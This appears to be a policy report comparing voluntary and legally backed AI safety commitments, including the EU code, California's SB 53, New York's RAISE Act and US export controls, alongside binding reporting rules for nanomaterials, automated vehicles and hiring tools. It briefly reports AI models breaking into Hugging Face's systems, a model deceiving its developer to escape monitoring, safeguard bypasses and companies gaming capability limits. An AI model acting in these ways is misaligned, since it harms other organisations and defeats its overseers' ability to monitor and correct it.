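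A limit on perplexity would be far more precise than most earlier commitments. An evaluator could keep a set of recent, unpublished texts, run every company's model on them and publish the results. Models split text into tokens differently, so the evaluator would have to make a routine adjustment to the scores to make them comparable. The companies wouldn't have to reveal how they trained their models. The proposal would also partly address the Future of Life Institute's complaint that companies had called for a joint slowdown without defining what would trigger it.

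Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards.

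Kaplan's objections are serious. A company subject to a limit wants its model to look less capable than it is. Training a model to be a helpful assistant can make it much more useful but worse at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay under the limit without giving up the abilities the limit is meant to control. Reinforcement learning can improve a model's coding or hacking in the same way. Language models have also predicted text better than people for years, so perplexity is a poor measure of how far a model exceeds human ability at anything else.

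A limit is still possible despite these problems, but it should probably rest on several measures, including tests of what models can do with tools. That would make the limit harder to game but more expensive to check. Kaplan's decision to publish Anthropic's figures is a useful start, although they remain unverified until someone independent repeats the measurement.

The requirement to show adequate safeguards would be harder to check than the limit. Perplexity can't measure whether a company would notice a misbehaving model or whether its filters run on every conversation. Anthropic's contractor chats and OpenAI's week-long delay in discovering the Hugging Face attack were failures of this kind. An evaluator would need access to internal records, freedom to publish its conclusions, and employees who can speak to it safely. It would also need to see models that a company uses only internally,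 since one of the models in the Hugging Face attack had never been released.

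## What changes when AI commitments are tied to law?

Legal backing has given AI commitments deadlines and penalties, but there is little evidence so far that it has made the leading developers more careful. Most of the large companies that signed the EU's code of practice had already published safety frameworks, and California's safety law mainly requires them to follow what they publish. In June 2026, the US government used an export order and a request to change how two companies released their models, and both changes came within days. The government has since written a framework for future releases but refuses to publish it.

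### How the EU code works

The AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. They must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large cyberattacks or loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

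The Act gives little detail on how to comply, so 13 independent experts drew up a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Of its three chapters, those on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, and the one on safety and security is for developers whose models carry systemic risk (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025).

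Under the safety and security chapter, a company writes a safety framework, assesses each advanced model against it and reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It also promises to report serious incidents and to go ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable.

A company that signs the EU code of practice can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that don't sign have to show compliance in other ways. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) adds that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But the code offers weaker protection than a harmonised standard, because following it does not create a legal presumption that the company complies.

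| Position on the code | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all of it | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Did not sign | Meta, and all Chinese developers |

The European Commission lists the full signatories. Euronews counted 26 companies among the first to sign and reported Meta's objection that the code restricts innovation. According to TechInformed, xAI accused the parts of the code it did not sign of "overreach", and no Chinese company had signed. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal suggests that those companies had a choice, although Meta has to obey the AI Act either way.

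### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package called the AI Omnibus. It postponed several deadlines but did not change the ones for general-purpose models.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose AI developers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
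| Machine-readable marking of AI content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) and a longer account, 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), give the new dates. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

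Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand a developer's documents, evaluate its models, order it to correct problems and restrict its models' access to the EU market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

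The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer of a general-purpose model in the first four months. This is weak evidence that developers are complying, since the Commission took two years to fine X under the Digital Services Act. Capacity may be a bigger problem. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. They have to judge the work of companies that employ thousands.

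The AI Office also depends on others to tell it what happens inside these companies. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the EU learned of it from a company blog post, according to Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act. It isn't clear that the Act obliged OpenAI to tell the Commission, because one of the models involved had never been released. As 高 explains, the Commission has since opened three complaint channels: one for the public, one for companies that build products on someone else's model, and a confidential one for whistleblowers.

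Far more organisations signed a newer EU code on labelling AI-generated content, with over 180 signatories by the end of July 2026. The labelling duty covers many more companies than the rules on general-purpose models, and companies had also scored better on labelling than on any other promise they made to the White House.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, instead requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) explains that the Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500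 million.

The framework has to address catastrophic risk. Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers* defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

Most of the Act's duties closely resemble promises that companies made to the White House in 2023 or in Seoul in 2024.

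| Earlier promise | Duty under SB 53 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Publish one and follow it | Breaking the framework is now illegal |
| Set thresholds for severe risks | Include thresholds in the framework | The company still chooses them |
| Do not develop or deploy a model if its risks stay above the threshold | None | The promise remains voluntary |
| Report on every significant new model | Publish a report by the time of release | A late report is now a violation |
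| Test models by attacking them | Summarise risk assessments and describe any outside evaluations | No duty to use outside evaluators |
| Share information about risks | Report critical safety incidents to the state, and summarise the risks of models used internally | Reports now have deadlines |
| Protect model weights | Explain in the framework how the company does it | No minimum standard |
| Empower safety teams | Protect whistleblowers | Employees can sue over retaliation |
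| Reward outsiders who report flaws | None | The promise remains voluntary |

A developer must report an incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Summaries of internal risks are due every three months, but according to the National Law Review, a company may set another reasonable schedule in writing.

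The Act also closes some of the gaps that companies used in 2025. OpenAI, for example, decided that GPT-4.1 was not a "frontier" model and so needed no safety report. California defines the term by a threshold for the computing used in training, so a company can no longer decide which releases count. However, few developers publish how much computing they use, so outsiders often won't be able to tell whether a model is over the threshold.

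Under SB 53, large developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their safety frameworks. The Act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time (WSGR Data Advisor, 2025). US consumer law already prohibited some such deception, but a false claim in a safety framework that few customers read would be easier to pursue under SB 53.

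California's penalties are small for companies of this size. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, a 1% chance of the maximum EU fine amounts to an expected loss of €6 million, which is more than the full California penalty for one violation. But penalties for multiple violations can add up, and a company found to have lied about safety could lose customers.

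No enforcement action under SB 53 appears to have become public in the law's first eleven months. Incident reports are confidential, so no one outside the state government can count them. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries of them each year from 2027.

Even those summaries may leave out events that many people would consider serious. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into another company's systems without hurting anyone might not qualify.

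### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act has no compliance record yet because it was not due to take effect until 1 January 2027. The bill weakened considerably before it became law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was close to the most demanding promise from Seoul. It set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

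Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed the prohibition and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. Developers must still publish a framework and follow it, so New York's requirements are now much the same as California's on most lines of the table above. New York's law is stricter on incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours, and it assigns oversight of developers to a new office in the state's financial regulator.

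### Voluntary review under pressure

The federal government had no comparable law, and in June 2026 it tried to get early access to new models by invitation. Executive Order 14409 told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out how it should work:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
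2. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The government's role in deciding who could use a model first was a bigger change than its early access to models. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to let NIST, the federal standards agency, examine major models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

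Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls, a binding power, against Anthropic. These controls normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. Commerce barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Anthropic's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that complying required it to switch off both models for everyone.

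The government was worried that attackers could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that it had seen evidence only of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic had a stake in the outcome because it wanted its product back. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders can't check either side's account.

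| Date in 2026 | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs the executive order | |
| 12 June | Commerce restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic switches off both models |
| Late June | Commerce allows Mythos 5 for selected organisations | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 only to partners it has named to the government |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | Anthropic promises closer cooperation |
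| 1 July | | Anthropic starts to restore Fable 5 |
| 8 July | The government reportedly approves a broad release of GPT-5.6 | |

In exchange for its models' return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and report them, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos (Cybersecurity News, 2026). Commerce reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed, which makes them far easier to enforce than anything Anthropic agreed to in 2023.

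Two White House offices asked OpenAI, which was not under export controls, to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had made such a request before an American company's launch. OpenAI agreed but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". In OpenAI's own tests, the model had not reached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities in the company's safety framework, so OpenAI limited a release that its framework apparently allowed.

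### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026) that the government now has a "de facto" licensing system. The center's fuller account, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that no single step amounted to licensing, but that together the steps let the administration set the standards for a model, choose its first users and decide when the public gets it. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it had good reason to treat a request as an order.

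Some people on the other side of politics agree. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, who describes an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. The Trump administration began its term by rescinding a Biden-era requirement to share safety tests with the government, which it considered too burdensome.

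Defenders of the order can point out that it explicitly rules out any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. A scholar quoted in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* considered it much better than proposals to turn frontier AI into a licensed industry. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* also described it as a victory for people who want AI to develop quickly. Both comments concern the order itself, not the export controls.

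The restrictions were also short. Anthropic's models were unavailable to the general public for 19 days, and OpenAI waited 12 days for approval of a broad release. OpenAI calls its decision voluntary, and no law required it to agree. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate.

Other critics thought the order was too weak. A week before the export controls, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) wrote in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order had the basic elements of a workable system but was not mandatory. The Congressional Research Service similarly warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part.

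"Licensing in practice" fairly describes June and July 2026, when two companies waited for the government's approval before selling their best models to the public. It is harder to apply the phrase to the whole industry since then, because outsiders don't know how many models the government has reviewed or whether it has objected to any. In one respect companies are worse off than under a real licensing law, which would normally give them published criteria and a right to appeal.

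This may be why the companies want clearer rules. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were pressing the administration to codify the review process. Anthropic went further in its June statement, accepting that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by statute.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

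The administration finished its voluntary framework around the start of August but did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was still secret. By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act, as Allen (2026) explains on the group's website in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

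On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, citing exemptions for classified material, information protected by other statutes, and internal deliberations. The records include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

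The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published test of hacking ability could help developers train their models to do badly on it, and might show attackers what to aim for. But these reasons don't explain why the government can't disclose which models the framework covers or how long a review lasts. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified and publishing a simple screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

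Outsiders cannot measure compliance with the framework without its text. Researchers could at least score the 2023 White House commitments against their published wording.

### Did legal backing change what companies do?

US government pressure produced the clearest change in conduct. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but switched to a limited one at the government's request, so its original plan serves as a baseline. Anthropic objected to the directive but obeyed it the same day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If so, Anthropic complied with an order after refusing a request on the same subject.

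In terms of the decision rule used for cookies and bank loans, the sanction (S) was the loss of a company's most valuable product, and its probability (p) was close to 1 once Commerce had acted. Neither the EU nor California has yet made a developer face a near-certain loss of that size.

The EU code has a strong selection effect. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had published safety frameworks before the code existed, and all six signed it in full. Signing took less work for them than for a company starting from nothing. A signature is also a poor guide to the quality of a company's safety practices. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave an F to Mistral, which had signed the whole code, and a D+ to Meta, which had refused to sign.

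Mistral's case also shows how hard it is for outsiders to check compliance with the EU's code. The company had not published a full safety framework by July 2026, but this doesn't prove that it broke the code, because signatories send their frameworks to the AI Office and must publish summaries only where doing so helps to reduce risk. The AI Office may know more about European compliance than anyone knew about the earlier promises, but the public knows little more than before. Compliance with California's law is easier for outsiders to check, because anyone who looks for a framework can see if it is missing.

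Legal backing may also make companies more careful about what they promise. Under SB 53, a company that writes a demanding framework takes on a legal risk that a rival with a vague one avoids. A company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with the California law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause from the voluntary policy.

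Little of this can be attributed to the law. Anthropic blamed competition, and OpenAI loosened its own framework in April 2025, before California or the EU had finished their texts. Large platforms did cut their commitments shortly before the EU's disinformation code gained legal weight, so the incentive to do this is real, but its effect on AI developers is unproven.

The EU code may even preserve a version of the promise that companies have been weakening elsewhere. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI remain signatories, so each is still committed to going ahead with an advanced model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Each company sets its own criteria for "acceptable", but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to examine the model and disagree.

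## Are binding rules followed any better?

Binding rules reach companies that would not volunteer, but many of them still comply badly or not at all. A British scheme that invited reports on nanomaterials received 11 in two years. When France made such reports compulsory, 670 French companies and other organisations filed them in the first year, though most of the early technical data was unusable. In New York City, researchers checked 391 employers under a binding law on hiring software and found the required audit on the websites of only 18.

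### Nanomaterials

Nanomaterials contain particles between 1 and 100 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Manufacturers use them in products such as sunscreen, paint and food. A substance can behave differently at this size and may be more toxic. In the mid-2000s, governments knew little about who was making or using these materials.

The UK's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) ran a voluntary reporting scheme from September 2006 to September 2008. Defra (2009) said it wanted evidence for a better informed debate about controls. It sent its consultation document to more than 120 interested parties and received 37 replies, over three times the number of submissions the scheme later received. By May 2008 the scheme had received nine submissions, none of them in the latest quarter (Bergeson, 2008). The next quarterly report put the total at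 11, nine from industry and two from universities (CSEP Library, 2009).

The EPA tried harder with its own voluntary programme, which opened in January 2008. Before and during the programme, it contacted over 150 companies and 11 trade associations and spoke at more than 30 meetings. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) records that 29 companies and associations had reported on 123 materials by 8 December 2008. Four companies had also agreed to help produce new test data.

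The EPA judged that the programme "can be considered successful" but acknowledged large gaps. Very few submissions included studies of toxicity or of what happens to the material in the environment. The agency also compared the submissions with two public databases and identified about 91 existing chemicals that companies were probably selling in nanoscale form. The submissions covered 28 of these, and companies reported commercial production of only 15.

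*EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009), a press release from the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, put coverage lower, at less than 10% of more than 1,000 nanomaterials probably in commercial production. The two figures differ mainly because one chemical can come in many sizes and shapes, each counted as a separate nanomaterial. Neither total is exact, because the databases included foreign suppliers and didn't reliably separate commercial products from research samples.

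France passed a law in 2010 and opened a compulsory register of nanoscale substances in January 2013. Anyone who makes, imports or distributes more than 100 grams of such a substance in a year must declare it, with a separate declaration for each substance. OPPBTP's *Article L523-4 du Code de l'environnement* (2023) lists the penalty for failing to declare as €3,000, plus a possible €300 a day.

| | UK scheme, 2006–2008 | US programme, to December 2008 | French register, 2013 | French register, 2025 |
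|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to report | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who reported | 11 submissions | 29 companies and associations | 670 French entities | 1,092 French entities |
| Reports | 11 | 123 materials | 3,409 declarations | 9,799 declarations |
| Different chemicals | – | 58 | 243 | 222 |

The French figures come from the environment ministry's *Éléments issus des déclarations des substances à l’état nanoparticulaire* (2026). They include some declarations by foreign suppliers, who are not required to report but can do so to help their French customers.

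The number of reports makes the French register look more successful than it was. Most French declarants are distributors, so the register can count the same material at every step of the supply chain, from the manufacturer to the final professional user. It also covers pesticides and cosmetics, which fall outside the American chemicals law that the EPA's programme was based on. French companies report every year, while the EPA mainly asked for information that companies already had.

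Counting chemicals instead of reports removes much of the duplication. France collected reports on 243 chemicals and the United States on 58, a ratio of about four to one, compared with almost 28 to one for the number of reports. Some of the remaining difference reflects the wider scope of the French scheme and the growth of the industry between 2008 and 2013. But France has a much smaller economy, so the difference is still fairly good evidence that the legal duty brought in materials that a voluntary request would have missed.

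Many French organisations seem to have ignored the duty to declare at first. The number that declared rose from 670 in 2013 to 1,490 in 2014. The industry is unlikely to have doubled in a year, so more than half of those that should have declared in 2013 probably didn't. The number of chemicals declared rose only from 243 to 277, so the organisations that first declared in 2014 mostly reported substances that others had already declared.

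### What the French register contained

Many of the declarations contained little useful information. ANSES, the French health and safety agency that manages the register, examined the 52,000 declarations from the register's first five years. Its *Nanomaterials* (2020) reports that 90% of the data describing the materials, such as particle size and surface charge, were unusable. Only 10% of the declarations gave correct information about how the material was used.

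The form was partly to blame. To help companies at the start, the authorities had let them answer "information unavailable" to some questions, and did not remove this option for producers and importers until January 2022. Poor data from the first company in a supply chain can also spread to those after it, because a company can copy its supplier's description of a substance by entering the supplier's declaration number. Companies did this in 92% of declarations in 2025.

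Some declarants put in very little effort. In 2025, their entries for the type of article included "Xxxxx", "4675" and dozens of misspellings of "not applicable".

The register has improved since then. ANSES's *Exploitation des données issues de la déclaration annuelle des substances à l’état* (2025) concluded that the register now largely traces the substances but still provides only fragmentary information on their uses and on workers' exposure. ANSES recommended simpler forms, an end to exemptions and more support for inspectors.

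French authorities can also demand toxicity and exposure data from declarants, but according to the ministry's 2026 report, they have never done so. France knows far more about which companies handle nanomaterials than Britain or the United States did in 2009, though the register has added little direct evidence on whether the materials are dangerous.

### Automated vehicles

American regulators asked developers of automated vehicles to describe their safety work, and later ordered them to report crashes. In September 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) invited developers to publish voluntary safety self-assessments. Its guidance suggested 12 subjects, including cybersecurity and how a vehicle reaches a safe state when something fails. Companies decided what to write and didn't need NHTSA's approval.

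Uber first published an assessment in November 2018, eight months after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, recommended in 2019 that NHTSA require the assessments and evaluate them.

In June 2021 NHTSA instead issued a standing general order that required manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems or driver assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person watches the road. Companies had to report the more serious crashes within a day of learning about them, and less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly. A company that failed to report risked fines of more than $20,000 a day.

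The first results, published in June 2022, covered about ten months. Companies reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them in Teslas, and 130 involving automated driving systems. Readers could not have learned this from the self-assessments, because a company could describe its safety methods without mentioning a crash.

These figures can't show which company was safest. The order didn't require companies to report how many miles their vehicles had driven. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, so Tesla probably learned about crashes that other manufacturers missed. The order required companies to report only the crashes they knew about, so a company with poor data could look safer while still complying.

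Some reports were also late or incomplete. In October 2023 a vehicle belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car had hit her. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. In 2024 it agreed to pay the regulator $1.5 million and, separately, a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because it had submitted some reports months after the crashes.

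NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash instead of one. They no longer have to report a driver assistance crash just because a vehicle was towed, and they have to report minor automated driving crashes only if property damage exceeds $1,000. These changes reduce paperwork on small incidents, but they also make any fall in reported crashes after June 2025 weak evidence of safer vehicles.

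The voluntary assessments and the crash reports covered different information, so comparing them can't show how many companies would have reported crashes voluntarily. A company might prefer the voluntary assessment because it can present its strengths there, while a crash report mostly gives regulators, journalists and competitors something to use against it.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

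New York City's Local Law 144 is hard law, backed by fines, but few employers have visibly complied with it. The city council passed it in November 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion in the city must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the year before using it. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

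The auditor's main calculation is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most frequently selected group. If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6, keep using the tool and still comply. But it may be sued for discrimination, with its own audit as evidence.

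For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched employers' websites for the required documents, as a job seeker might. Of 391 employers, 18 (4.6%) had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other factors, including human judgement. An employer can decide that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, and it doesn't have to tell anyone how it reached that conclusion.

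A missing audit may therefore mean that the employer uses no such tool, that it uses one in a way the law doesn't cover, or that it is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Eighteen audits would mean 90% compliance if only 20 of the employers used a covered tool, but 9% if 200 did. Nobody outside the companies knows which figure is closer to the truth. The city could have avoided most of this uncertainty by requiring each large employer to post either an audit or a statement that it uses no covered tool.

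Companies also have little incentive to comply. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, although each day of use can count separately. The total is therefore small unless the city penalizes many days of use, and the chance of being fined depends on whether anyone looks for violations.

The city did little to check whether companies complied. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. Candidates can't easily complain about a tool they don't know exists, and when the state auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three-quarters were misdirected. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while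 the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

Those 17 cases are better evidence of noncompliance than the 373 missing audits, because the auditors looked more closely at each company. But these are still only potential violations, and 32 companies are too few to estimate compliance across the city.

### Speed, cost and reach

Soft law is often faster to adopt than binding rules, but how much faster depends on whether a government already has the legal powers it needs. The EPA held its first public meeting on a voluntary nanomaterials programme in June 2005 and opened the programme in January 2008, after an advisory committee, further meetings and two scientific consultations. France took four years to get from its first proposal to an open register. NHTSA introduced its binding crash order more quickly than the EPA introduced its voluntary programme. It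 needed no new law, because Congress had already given it the power to demand information from manufacturers.

How often binding rules are revised varies just as much. NHTSA amended its order three times in four years. The French register still uses a definition based on a 2011 European Commission recommendation, although the Commission revised that recommendation in 2022. In February 2026, ANSES was still analysing how the newer definition would affect declarations. The register currently excludes substances in which fewer than half of the particles are nanoscale, and ANSES has warned that these may also be harmful.

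Cost is harder to compare, because none of these programmes measured what companies spent for each useful piece of information. The EPA's experience suggests that voluntary programmes can take governments considerable effort, since it had to try to recruit more than 150 companies to get 29 submitters. Compulsory reporting moves more of the work to companies, including small ones, and much of that work is wasted if most of what they file is unusable. The average French declarant filed about eight declarations in 2025, and some companies further down the supply chain complained that suppliers sent them the necessary information too late.

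The advantage of binding rules is clearest when companies are unwilling to act. Cruise, for example, would probably not have volunteered a report on the pedestrian its car dragged. But a legal duty alone is often not enough, as the early failures on cookie consent and the weak response to Global Privacy Control show.

Leakage affects both kinds of rule. The French duty doesn't bind foreign suppliers or cover finished consumer products, and ANSES also wanted it extended to exports. A New York employer can avoid Local Law 144 by giving its recruiters more discretion over a tool's scores. This may improve decisions or only change how the employer describes them. Nobody has a good estimate of how often either happens, because there are no records of hiring tools comparable to the loan data that revealed leakage in bank lending.

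### Does soft law prepare the ground for legislation or delay it?

Supporters of soft law argue that a voluntary text lets a government learn what works before it makes anything compulsory. For example, in 2018 the UK government published a code of practice for the security of internet-connected products, such as cameras and baby monitors. The first of its 13 guidelines asked manufacturers to stop using the same default password on every device. A European standards body turned the code into a technical standard. Since April 2024, a British law has banned shared default passwords and required manufacturers to publish a contact for reporting flaws and the minimum period for which they will provide security updates.

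The voluntary code made the law easier to write, because legislators could choose three requirements that engineers had already tested and companies understood. The code did less to improve compliance in the meantime. In 2018, a survey for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, found that fewer than one in ten manufacturers had a public policy for handling reports of security flaws. Several years later, still only about a quarter had one. California's AI safety law likewise turned several of the companies' voluntary promises into legal duties.

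Critics reply that an industry can use a voluntary promise to delay binding rules. In 1998 European carmakers promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, from about 186 in 1995. The European Commission accepted this instead of proposing a law. By 2007 the Commission had concluded that the industry would miss the target, and the 2008 average was about 154 grams. The EU adopted binding limits in 2009, with a target of 130 grams by 2015, and carmakers met it two years early.

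The promise probably delayed legislation by several years, though not necessarily by the full decade, because countries with large car industries might have blocked a law in 1998. The binding rule was also less successful than it looks. It relied on laboratory tests, and much of the improvement they showed did not occur on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that the gap between laboratory and real-world emissions grew from about 9% in 2001 to about 42% in 2015.

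Nanomaterials provide some support for each view. In its interim report, the EPA said it was considering compulsory powers to fill the gaps, so the weak response did help make the case for a binding rule. Environmental Defense Fund's *Nano reporting goes mandatory* (2009) made the same argument about governments more widely, with France as its first example. But the EPA didn't finalise a compulsory reporting rule until January 2017, eight years later. ANSES still doesn't list Britain among the European countries with a register.

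Defra started with a voluntary scheme because officials knew too little to design controls. That is a good reason to postpone a ban or an exposure limit, since a mistake could do real damage, but a much weaker reason to postpone a reporting duty, which exists to find out what officials don't know. France required companies to identify their materials without first deciding which were dangerous, and NHTSA ordered crash reports without deciding how safe an automated vehicle had to be.
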